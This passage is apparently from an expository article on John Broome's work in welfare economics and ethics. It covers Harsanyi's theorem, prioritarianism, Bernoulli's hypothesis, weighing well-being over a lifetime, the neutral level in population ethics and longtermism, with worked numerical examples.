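The defence also makes the proof harder to carry out. The proof combines any level for Ann with any level for Bob, but Ann can't be at "1, and unfairly worse off than Bob" in an outcome where Bob is also at 1. Disappointment raised the same problem in the Allais case, but it is more serious here because the unfairness to one person depends directly on what the other gets.

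### Inequality and risk

Even if the premises hold, the utilities in the sum may not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider a case where utility is the square root of well-being. The distribution (5, 5) then has a value of √5 + √5, or about 4.47, and (10, 0) has a value of about 3.16. The equal distribution is better although total well-being is the same. For one person, 5 for sure has a utility of about 2.24, and an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of about 1.58, so the sure 5 is better.

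On this scale, the attitudes to inequality and to risk match exactly, since (10, 0) is only as good as (2.5, 2.5) and the gamble is only as good for a person as 2.5 for sure. Anyone who thinks removing this inequality is worth half the total well-being must therefore think removing the risk is worth half a single person's expected well-being. Broome calls this consequence remarkable, because inequality raises questions of fairness between people that one person's risk does not.

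A ranking that adds up a function of this shape is prioritarian. Each extra unit of well-being counts for less the more a person already has, whatever other people have. The philosopher Derek Parfit drew attention to the view in a 1991 lecture, using an example from Thomas Nagel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) presents the example with numbers. A family can move to the city, where a sick child can get treatment, or to a suburb that suits his healthy sibling. The healthy child's well-being would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the sick child's would be 10 and 9. Utilitarians choose the suburb, because its total is 34 and the city's is 30. Prioritarians may choose the city, but only if they give strong priority to the worse off. Adding up the square roots of well-being still favours the suburb, by 8 to about 7.6.

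Since priority does not depend on comparisons with others, prioritarians who add up square roots in each outcome find G and H equally good. Parfit saw this independence as an advantage. Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself must say that it would be in one way better if the better off lost their advantage and nobody gained. Parfit found this implausible and thought prioritarians could avoid saying it.

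Broome denies that levelling down, which means lowering the better-off to the level of the worse-off, separates prioritarians from egalitarians. We can write a prioritarian ranking as total well-being minus the badness of inequality. Suppose the ranking adds the square roots of two people's well-being. Then (9, 1) is as good as (4, 4), so inequality makes a total of 10 worth only 8, a loss of 2. Lowering the better-off person to 1 removes that loss, so the change is better in one respect. The prioritarian still thinks (1, 1) is worse overall than (9, 1), but an egalitarian may think so too.

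Broome thinks Harsanyi's theorem is by far the strongest argument for prioritarianism. The theorem shows that each person contributes separately to overall good. Suppose we also assume that moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. Then each person's contribution must rise more and more slowly as their well-being increases, as prioritarians say. Harsanyi drew the utilitarian conclusion only because he took utility to measure well-being.

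### Bernoulli's hypothesis and the measure of good

Amartya Sen and later John Weymark objected to this last step. Greaves (2017) reconstructs the exchange in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Sen accepted that social utility might be a sum of individual utilities. But someone can accept this and still deny that social welfare is a sum of individual welfare, because those utilities may not measure welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted people to act as utilitarians while refusing to describe themselves that way, which he called a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This doesn't answer Sen, since choosing by the sum of utilities is utilitarian only if utility measures welfare.

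Bernoulli's hypothesis would close the gap. It holds that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected well-being is at least as great. Broome named it after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 showed how $100 for sure could be better than an even chance of $200 or nothing. An extra dollar does less good to someone who already has more, so avoiding risks to money can make sense even for someone who doesn't mind risks to her good. Bernoulli did not consider that risks to good might themselves be bad.

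Broome imagines that the goodness of a day depends only on how many hours a person spends thinking about philosophy. Under Bernoulli's hypothesis, one hour for sure is exactly as good as an even chance of two hours or none. Many people would think the certain hour is better, and expected utility theory allows this.

Broome nevertheless defends the hypothesis by applying to gambles his view that the greater of two benefits is the one that counts for more. Suppose an ordinary holiday is better for Ann than an even chance of a wonderful holiday or a dreadful one. Compared with the ordinary holiday, the gamble offers a possible gain and an equally likely loss. Since the gamble is worse, the loss counts for more, and on Broome's view that makes it the larger change in her well-being. If we compare enough gambles in this way, the resulting scale of her well-being is her utility.

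Broome admits that this argument is weak on its own, because the gamble might be worse just for being risky. He thinks the addition theorem makes it much stronger. The same utilities also determine how a gain to Ann weighs against a loss to Bob, so one scale works in both contexts, and he looks for further support in how good adds up over time. This is a good reason to find the scale useful, but less clearly a reason to think it measures well-being, since a prioritarian who accepts the theorem's premises expects the same match. In *General and Personal Good* (2015), Broome himself presents the theorem as linking prioritarianism with avoiding risk and utilitarianism with neutrality about it.

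Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest another argument. Given impartiality, the theorem implies that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone, and neutrality stands out because it treats gains and losses symmetrically. But a mild aversion to risk could also be correct for everyone, so the argument gives the hypothesis only modest support.

Broome's defence raises a challenge for prioritarians, who say that a unit of well-being counts for less when it goes to someone better off. They need to define that unit independently of how much it counts. Otherwise we could take the square root of each person's well-being as the measure of well-being itself, and a prioritarian who adds up those square roots would be a utilitarian.

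According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prioritarians can reply that the original scale and the square-root scale disagree about the sizes of gains. A gain from 4 to 16 is three times as large as a gain from 0 to 4 on the original scale, but the two are equal on the square-root scale. We should choose a measure because it is a plausible account of well-being, not because it fits a moral ranking. Prioritarians still have to find such a measure.

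If prioritarians do find a measure of well-being that doesn't depend on Bernoulli's hypothesis, they can reject the hypothesis and use the principle of personal good against utilitarians. Suppose that the goodness of a prospect for a person is the expected square root of her well-being. Ann and Bob can each have 4 for sure, or toss a coin that gives both of them 10 or both 0. Certainty is better for each, since its utility is 2 and the gamble's is about 1.58. But the gamble has the higher expected total well-being, 10 against 8, so a utilitarian who adds up well-being must prefer the prospect that is worse for both of them. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots prefers certainty.

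### Better for everyone but worse overall

In *Prioritarianism for prospects* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz instead advises prioritarians to keep Bernoulli's hypothesis and give up the principle of personal good for prospects. They can still accept the principle for outcomes, where we know how everyone fares.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia shows the difference. A coin toss decides whether Carlie gets 80 and Dave 20, or the reverse. The alternative gives both the same level for certain. If each person's well-being counts by its square root, 80 and 20 are exactly as good as 45 each, so a certain level of 46 gives the better outcome whichever way the coin lands. But Carlie and Dave each expect 50 from the gamble, so by Bernoulli's hypothesis the gamble is better for both. Rabinowicz concludes that the certain prospect is morally better even though it is worse for everyone. On his view,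 which he describes as driving "a sharp wedge between prudence and morality", priority affects moral evaluation but not what is good for a person.

This also answers Broome's challenge about measurement, as Rabinowicz noted in *Prioritarianism and uncertainty* (2001). We can use gambles to measure each person's well-being and then give that well-being less moral weight at higher levels, so the scale of well-being and the scale of its moral value no longer have to match.

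David McCarthy gave up a different premise in 2006. His version applies priority to people's expectations, so it ranks the gamble that gives Carlie and Dave an expected 50 each above the certain 46. It satisfies the principle of personal good, but the gamble's outcome is worse however the coin lands.

Rabinowicz's view has a strange consequence when only one person is affected. Suppose a doctor can give Ann 4 for sure or an even chance of 10 or 0. The gamble is better for Ann, who can expect 5 from it. But the certain 4 is morally better on the square-root scale, so the doctor has a moral reason to choose the worse prospect for her only patient. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that in such a case it is reasonable to do what is best for the patient, and that trade-offs between people are different because they raise questions of fairness. Broome complains that they seem to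 affirm all three premises of Harsanyi's theorem while denying its conclusion. To keep their view, they have to say which premise is false.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012) describes two boys, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, at a utility of 0.8. The other would give one boy perfect sight, at 1, and leave the other with a severe impairment, at 0.65. Each boy has an even chance of perfect sight with the second medicine, so it gives each an expected utility of 0.825 and is better for both in expectation.

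Teresa is an egalitarian. If she knew that Adam would be the lucky one, she would choose the equal medicine for Bill's sake, and if she knew it would be Bill, she would choose it for Adam's. She therefore knows that she would choose the equal medicine if she had full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that it is irrational not to choose it now. A guardian for each boy would agree to the risky medicine, but only because neither guardian knows which boy will lose. The argument does not apply when there is only one patient, because with full information she would sometimes choose the risky medicine and sometimes not, so it avoids the strange consequence of Rabinowicz's view.

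The argument assumes that Teresa is right to prefer 0.8 for both boys to 1 for one and 0.65 for the other, although the total is lower. A utilitarian would deny this. Broome could also ask whether the numbers include everything that matters to Adam and Bill, since Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve deliberately exclude the boys' interest in fair treatment from the utilities. If the unfairness of ending up worse off lowered the unlucky boy's utility by 0.1, each boy's expected utility from the risky medicine would be only 0.775, and the medicine that gives both 0.8 would be better for each of them. So part of the disagreement is about whether to count fairness as something good for people or as a separate consideration.

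The principle may also be ambiguous. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Mahtani argues that its usual statement is incomplete, because how good a prospect is for someone can depend on how we pick that person out. The risky medicine is better for Adam and for Bill, but not for "the boy whom it will leave worse off", who gets 0.65 instead of 0.8. Mahtani favours a reading on which a prospect must be better however we pick people out. On that reading, the principle no longer implies that the risky medicine is better. It also doesn't imply that G and H are equally good, since the person who does better in H gets 2 for sure from it and only an even chance of 2 or 1 from G. But Broome's proof requires such prospects to be equally good, so anyone who adopts this reading gives up the theorem as well.

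### Does well-being have a scale?

Broome has doubted that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another. Greaves develops a similar doubt into a defence of Harsanyi. Her example is a shipment of cubic boxes. We can easily tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which needs a wider door. But "twice as big" might mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Until we choose a meaning, the question of whether a box twice as big needs a door twice as wide has no answer.

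Greaves thinks that before decision theory, people probably agreed well enough on which lives were better, but their use of the word "well-being" didn't settle every question about how much better. On this view, Harsanyi chose one way to make the word precise and showed that, given his other premises, good is then a weighted sum of well-being. Sen's demand for proof that utility is well-being would have no determinate content, and the dispute would be "a semantic storm in a teacup". Greaves offers this view only tentatively. Her main argument is that a scale based on gambles at least reflects how much a change matters to a person, whereas a scale based on brain states might not.

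Prioritarians can avoid this conclusion if there is another natural way to measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk survey six candidates. The first three assign a good outcome a value of 1, or a suitable number of units, and a neutral outcome a value of 0.

| Method | How it assigns a number | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs between people | An outcome is worth 1/n if giving it to n people is as good as giving one person the good outcome | Overall good is the sum of well-being |
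| Trade-offs over time | A state is worth 1/n if n years in it are as good as one year in the good state | Well-being adds up over a life |
| Trade-offs between goods | Count how much pleasure, without any achievement, would make a life equally good | Pleasure and achievement contribute independently |
| Noticeable differences | Count the smallest steps in pleasure that a person can detect | Hedonism, and steps of equal value |
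| Physiology | Measure a hormone level or the firing rate of neurons | Hedonism, and a fixed link between body and well-being |
| Comparing changes | An outcome is halfway between two others if moving up to it is as good as moving on from it | People can compare changes directly |

Prioritarians cannot use the first method, because it assumes that we should add up well-being. The next two assume addition elsewhere, and each rules out a plausible possibility, such as that extra years do less good in a life that is already long. Counting noticeable steps implies that a person who can detect smaller differences gets more well-being from the same rise in income.

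Comparing changes is the most promising method, because it makes no assumption about what well-being consists in or how it adds up. But it requires us to judge, for example, that going from misery to contentment is as great an improvement as going from contentment to bliss, without considering gambles or whom to help first. Sen seems to have relied on judgements like this when he appealed to introspection. If we can make them reliably, Bernoulli's hypothesis is a substantive claim that may be false. Otherwise, two people who accept all the theorem's premises may agree on every choice between distributions of income or health, and differ only over whether to call their shared ranking utilitarian or prioritarian.

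## Time, future people and longtermism, 1991 to the present

In the last chapter of *Weighing Goods*, Broome turns from adding good across people to adding it across the years of a single life. He is looking for further evidence that utility measures well-being.

### Adding up the years of a life

The intertemporal addition theorem has the same form as the interpersonal one, with times in place of people. It concerns one person, Ann, and a fixed set of times. We can rank prospects by how good they are for Ann at each time, and by how good they are for her over her whole life. Suppose that all these rankings are coherent. Suppose also that they satisfy what Broome calls the principle of temporal good, which says that prospects equally good for her at every time are equally good for her overall, and that a prospect better for her at some time and worse at no time is better for her overall.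 We can then choose a utility function for each time so that the sum of these functions represents which prospects are better for Ann over her life. The interpersonal proof applies here because times and states form the same kind of grid as people and states.

The principle is more demanding than it looks. Suppose a coin toss determines how well Ann's thirties and forties go. A good decade counts as 8 and a poor one as 2, and each pair of numbers lists her thirties first.

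| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| K | (8, 8) | (2, 2) |
| L | (8, 2) | (2, 8) |

In both prospects each decade has an even chance of going well, so the principle implies that K and L are equally good for Ann. But L guarantees her one good decade, while K might leave her with none, so a cautious person could prefer L. If such caution is right, we can't judge Ann's decades separately, and the theorem doesn't apply to her life.

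In *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, Broome (1992) argues that anyone who accepts the principle of temporal good should also accept Bernoulli's hypothesis. Utilities can already be used to weigh gains against losses across states of nature and people, and given the principle, they can also be used to weigh a good year against a bad one. Because the same scale works for all these comparisons, Broome takes it to be the measure of good.

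Suppose we had a measure of how well a year goes other than utility, and a year's utility were the square root of that measure. Two years at 5 would then have a total utility of about 4.5, while a year at 9 followed by a year at 1 would have a total utility of 4. The even life would be better, although both lives contain 10 units on the other measure. So anyone who keeps the other measure must deny that the good of a life is the total of the good in its years.

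Broome allowed in 2021 that there is an attractive alternative to utility as a measure of well-being, modelled on the quality-adjusted life year that health economists use. On this measure, a life of constant quality contains twice as much well-being if it lasts twice as long. It might be good for Ann to avoid risks to her lifetime total, in which case utility would not measure her well-being and prioritarianism would be true. Broome had no objection to this. But someone who avoids such risks will prefer L, which gives 10 for certain, to K, which gives 16 or 4, so the alternative conflicts with the principle of temporal good.

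### How much the unity of a life matters

One reason to accept the principle comes from the metaphysics of persons. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that being the same person over time is a matter of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, which can be stronger or weaker. Ann at seventy may be only faintly connected to Ann at twenty. Broome calls theories like this "disuniting" because they deny that a person is fully unified over time.

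Many people had suspected that a disuniting theory supports utilitarianism. If the boundaries between people are less deep than we thought, perhaps we should care less about how good is distributed among them. Broome rejects this inference in *Utilitarian metaphysics?* (1991). If the divisions within a life are like the divisions between lives, then stretches of a life become the morally significant units, and we can still care about equality among those. Ann's suffering years ago would no longer be a reason to give extra weight to relieving her pain, but the fact that she is suffering more than Bob now still might be.

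Broome himself argued that if a life has no deep unity, it is harder to see why the value of one year should depend on what the other years contain. That supports the principle of temporal good, which in turn supports Bernoulli's hypothesis. Together with the interpersonal theorem, Bernoulli's hypothesis leads to the utilitarian principle of distribution. Broome called the argument "far from complete" and said he was not committed to either the metaphysics or the utilitarian principle. Someone who finds the utilitarian principle incredible can treat the argument as a reason to doubt that lives are disunited.

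By 2021 Broome accepted the utilitarian principle, with unfairness counted as a harm. He relied on Bernoulli's hypothesis and impartiality, and did not need the metaphysics of personal identity. Others have continued Parfit's line of argument, including Kowalczyk (2020), whose *Persons, Populations, and Value* develops new arguments that personal identity is unimportant in morality and examines their implications for population ethics.

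The main objection to adding up a person's well-being year by year is that the shape of a life may also matter. Cullity (2005), in a review of Broome's later book *Weighing Lives*, gives the example of Nelson Mandela. Mandela's well-being was low on Robben Island, but his triumph over that adversity made his life as a whole better for him. Replacing the prison years with comfortable ones might have improved those years but made his life as a whole worse.

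Broome has a possible answer, because he thinks the eventual success of a long project can make the earlier work good for the person at the time she was doing it. He calls this "backwards causation" of well-being. In Mandela's case it would mean that prison was good for him while he was there, which Cullity finds hard to accept. It would also mean judging the whole life first and then dividing its value among its years. The principle of temporal good might still hold, but it could no longer help anyone work out how good a life is. In *Weighing Lives* (2004) Broome offers addition over time only as a "default theory", open to revision. Adding up good across people doesn't depend on adding it up over time, because the interpersonal theorem starts from the good of whole lives.

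### From the same people to different people

Both theorems require a fixed set of locations. If Ann dies at sixty in one outcome and at eighty in another, she has a level of well-being between sixty and eighty only in the second, so we can't compare the outcomes year by year. Broome accepts that death harms people even though there is no time at which it harms them.

The same gap appears between people, because the principle of personal good compares prospects person by person and so can't compare two outcomes for someone who exists in only one of them. This hardly matters when a doctor is choosing between treatments for Ann and Bob, but it matters a great deal for decisions with long-run effects. A carbon tax changes how much people travel, and therefore who meets whom and which children they have, and it probably also changes how many people ever live. On its own, the 1991 theorem can't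 rank futures that contain different people, and it has no bearing on whether human extinction would be bad.

*Weighing Lives* extends the theorem in stages. Broome first compares populations of the same size with different members. He relies mainly on impartiality, which implies that a world in which Cath lives at level 5 is as good as one in which Dan lives at level 5 instead, if everyone else fares the same.

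He also changed his account of what makes two people's benefits equal. In 1991 he had held that benefits are equal when they count equally towards general good. He later saw that this would make it senseless to say that a future benefit counts for less than an equal benefit today. Broome thinks such discounting is wrong, but not nonsensical. In the later book, two people are equally well off if their lives are alike in every respect that affects their good. People can then disagree about whether equal benefits count equally.

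Comparing populations of different sizes is much harder. Many people believe that adding a person to the world has no value in itself, even if the person would have a good life. Broome discussed this belief in Broome and Morton's *The Value of a Person* (1994) and later named it the intuition of neutrality. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

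A shortage of resources doesn't explain the intuition. Broome points out in *Climate Change and Population Ethics* (2022) that people who are already alive also use resources every year, and we try hard to keep them alive. Most of us think it is bad to create someone who will suffer terribly, but above that we are neutral about lives across a wide range of well-being, not just at a single level.

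Broome argues that no such range can exist. Suppose it runs from 0 to 10, and three people live at 10. We could add Dan at 10 or at 1. If "neutral" means that adding him is exactly as good as not adding him, both enlarged worlds are as good as the original, so they are equally good. But they contain the same people, and Dan is far better off in one of them, so that world must be better.

One can avoid this by saying that the world with Dan is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as the world without him. Broome replies with the case of a man who would live to eighty. If we add a woman whose well-being is within the neutral range, the world is no worse. Suppose we then shorten the man's life to sixty and improve the woman's by more than enough to compensate, keeping her in the range. The world is now better than it was just after she was added, so it can't be worse than the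 original. Yet it differs from the original only by a serious loss to the man and the addition of the woman, so an addition that was supposed to be neutral has cancelled the loss.

Broome calls this "greedy" neutrality, and he thinks it makes the intuition useless for the decisions where we most need it. He cites an estimate that, without strong action, climate change will kill about seven million people a year in 2100. It will also change the number of people who ever live, probably by a lot. If that change is greedily neutral, it could cancel the badness of those deaths, and we would have to conclude that climate change is probably not bad. Broome finds this conclusion absurd and gives up the intuition. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, responds that the intuition is defensible if we interpret it correctly.

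### The neutral level

Without a neutral range, there can be at most one level at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. *Weighing Lives* measures each person's lifetime well-being from this neutral level and adds up the results:

Value = (w₁ − n) + (w₂ − n) + …

Here w₁ is the first person's lifetime well-being and n is the neutral level. Vallentyne gives an example with three people whose well-being is 1, 2 and 3, and a neutral level of 2. Their world scores −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. Without the first person, it scores 0 + 1 = 1, so it is better, even though total well-being falls from 6 to 5.

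The formula's ranking can differ from that of the 1991 sum only when the number of people changes, because n cancels out of every comparison if the population is fixed.

Broome sets zero well-being at the quality of life at which it is neither better nor worse for a person to go on living. The neutral level for adding a life may be well above that, so adding a life can make the world worse even if that life is worth continuing for the person who has it.

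This softens what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everyone has an excellent life. If the neutral level is 2, ten people at 10 have a total value of 80. A hundred people would all have to live above 2.8 to exceed that value, and a thousand would have to live above 2.08. No number of people at 2 or below could exceed it.

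Parfit argued that if, for every good population, some larger population is better although its members are slightly worse off, then small steps lead to the repugnant conclusion. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, shows that this doesn't follow, because wellbeing might fall at every step without ever passing some limit, such as 2. He finds the same mistake in Temkin's argument about a spectrum of pains.

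A high neutral level creates the opposite problem. With a level of 2, two people suffering at −1 score a total of −6, and seven people at 1 score a total of −7. The formula therefore ranks the suffering population above one in which every life is worth living. Lowering the level makes such results less common but brings back the repugnant conclusion.

Broome responds that the neutral level, n, is vague, so one world is definitely better than another only if it is better for every acceptable value of n. But vagueness can be greedy too. In Cullity's example, world M has people at 10, 10, 5 and 5, and it seems clearly better than world N, where the third person has only 1 and the fourth doesn't exist.

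| Neutral level | Value of M | Value of N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 21 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 9 | −6 | −6 |
| 10 | −10 | −9 |

If the vague zone runs from 0 to 10, M is not definitely better. A zone that stops below 9 gives the right answer here, but one can construct a similar case for any zone, however narrow. Broome concludes that the best theory will be a compromise, vague enough to soften both repugnant results but not so vague that obvious losses no longer make an outcome definitely worse. He accepts that any compromise will be somewhat counterintuitive.

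### Complaints on behalf of particular people

Vallentyne accepts adding up people's good when the population is fixed, but objects to this extension. Suppose Bob will live at level 5 whether or not we create Ann, and the best life Ann could have is at level 1. With a neutral level of 2, creating her makes the world worse. But nobody could complain, so Vallentyne thinks creating her can't be wrong. In another case, creating Ann at 3 would reduce Bob from 6 to 5. With a neutral level of 1, the world with Ann scores 6 and the world without her scores 5. If we must always do what is best, Bob has to give up a unit so that Ann can exist, but Vallentyne thinks not creating her wrongs no one.

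On his person-affecting view, an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, and you can't wrong a person by never creating her or by giving her the best life available. He accepts that someone choosing between creating one person at wellbeing level 4 and creating five different people at level 1 may do either.

Broome published a reply to Vallentyne in 2009, and his later work supplies two relevant answers. One is that the objection concerns what we may do, whereas the neutral level concerns which worlds are better. He thinks a couple might do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would make the world better. Vallentyne's cases count against Broome's ranking only if we are always required to do the best act, which Broome doesn't claim.

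The other is that person-affecting comparisons can form a cycle, as Broome argued in a 2016 reply to critics of his book *Climate Matters*. Cullity's review gives an example.

| World | Ann | Bob | Cath |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 1 | – |
| S | 1 | – | 10 |
| T | – | 10 | 1 |

Only Ann exists in both R and S, and R is better for her. Only Cath exists in both S and T, and S is better for her. Only Bob exists in both T and R, and T is better for him. So R is better than S, S is better than T, and T is better than R.

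Vallentyne can escape the circle because his conditions apply to acts and take account of all the options. If only R and S are available, choosing S wrongs Ann. If T is available too, his conditions rule out none of the three. He avoids a contradiction, but whether we may choose S depends on whether we could have chosen T.

### Longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral priorities of our time. According to a review quoted in the blog post *Population ethics*, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word, and adding up expected well-being makes tiny chances of extinction "swamp the moral mathematics". This calculation needs a view about the value of adding people to the population as well as a rule for adding up good, so it draws more on the subject of Broome's 2004 book than on the 1991 theorem.

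The documented connections with Broome divide in the same way. Hilary Greaves's 2017 defence of Harsanyi concerns the theorem that the 1991 book reworks. Broome later argued that adding a person and not adding her can't be equally good across a range of levels of wellbeing. Greaves has used this argument, and effective altruists cite it in online debates. MacAskill co-wrote the online textbook *An Introduction to Utilitarianism*, to which Broome contributed a guest essay on climate change in 2023.

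That essay is mostly about people who are alive now or soon will be. Broome estimates that $10 spent on carbon offsets saves about four hours of life, while $10 given to an effective malaria charity saves more than 500 hours. He adds that economists' estimates of the harm from emissions leave out the chance of human extinction and the effect on the number of births, which a utilitarian can't ignore.

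Many longtermists favour the total view, which in Broome's terms sets the neutral level at zero. An example shows how much this matters. Suppose one donation would give an existing child 70 more years of life. Another would slightly reduce the risk of nuclear war and lead, on average, to ten extra lives of 70 years each. Suppose also that each year of life contains one unit of well-being and that the donations have no other effects.

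| Neutral level for a life | Value of saving the child | Value of the ten extra lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 700 |
| 50 | 70 | 200 |
| 65 | 70 | 50 |

The child exists either way, so the neutral level doesn't affect the value of saving her. We subtract it ten times when we value the extra lives. If the level is vague between 50 and 65, neither donation is definitely better.

In *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992), Broome wrote that total and average utilitarianism differ most over extinction. It would be an inconceivable disaster on the total view, because of all the well-being that would be lost, but might not be very bad at all on some versions of the average view. In 2013 he conservatively estimated that an early extinction would prevent tens of trillions of people from existing, and said that their nonexistence, if it is bad, might dominate our calculations.

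Under Broome's formula, extinction deprives the world of value only if future lives would on average be above the neutral level, and he does not claim to know whether they would be. With trillions of lives, even slight vagueness about that level has enormous effects. If there would be ten trillion future people, raising the neutral level by one unit lowers the value of their existence by ten trillion units. If their average well-being falls within the range where the neutral level is vague, the formula doesn't determine whether losing those lives would be good or bad. The harm to people alive at the time might be too small by comparison to settle the question.

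Longtermists might respond by assigning a probability to each theory of population and choosing the act with the highest expected value. Broome argued in 2012 that this usually can't work. Total utilitarianism measures value in units of well-being, while average utilitarianism measures it in well-being per person. He compared averaging the two to averaging kilometres with kilometres per hour.

Broome does agree with longtermists that we should not discount future well-being. Discounting would make the long-run effects of population change negligible, but he points out that a constant rate would also make the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars far worse than the killing of millions in the two World Wars. If we discount only from the present onwards, the value of an event depends on when we judge it. We could then rightly choose an act as the best and later judge that we should undo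 it, even if nothing unexpected had happened.

Broome thinks that the most important consequences of climate change may be its effects on population, and that we don't yet know how to value them. He also leaves open the possibility that we have no moral responsibility for the size of the population. In that case, humanity's survival could be enormously good without giving us a duty to bring future people into existence.
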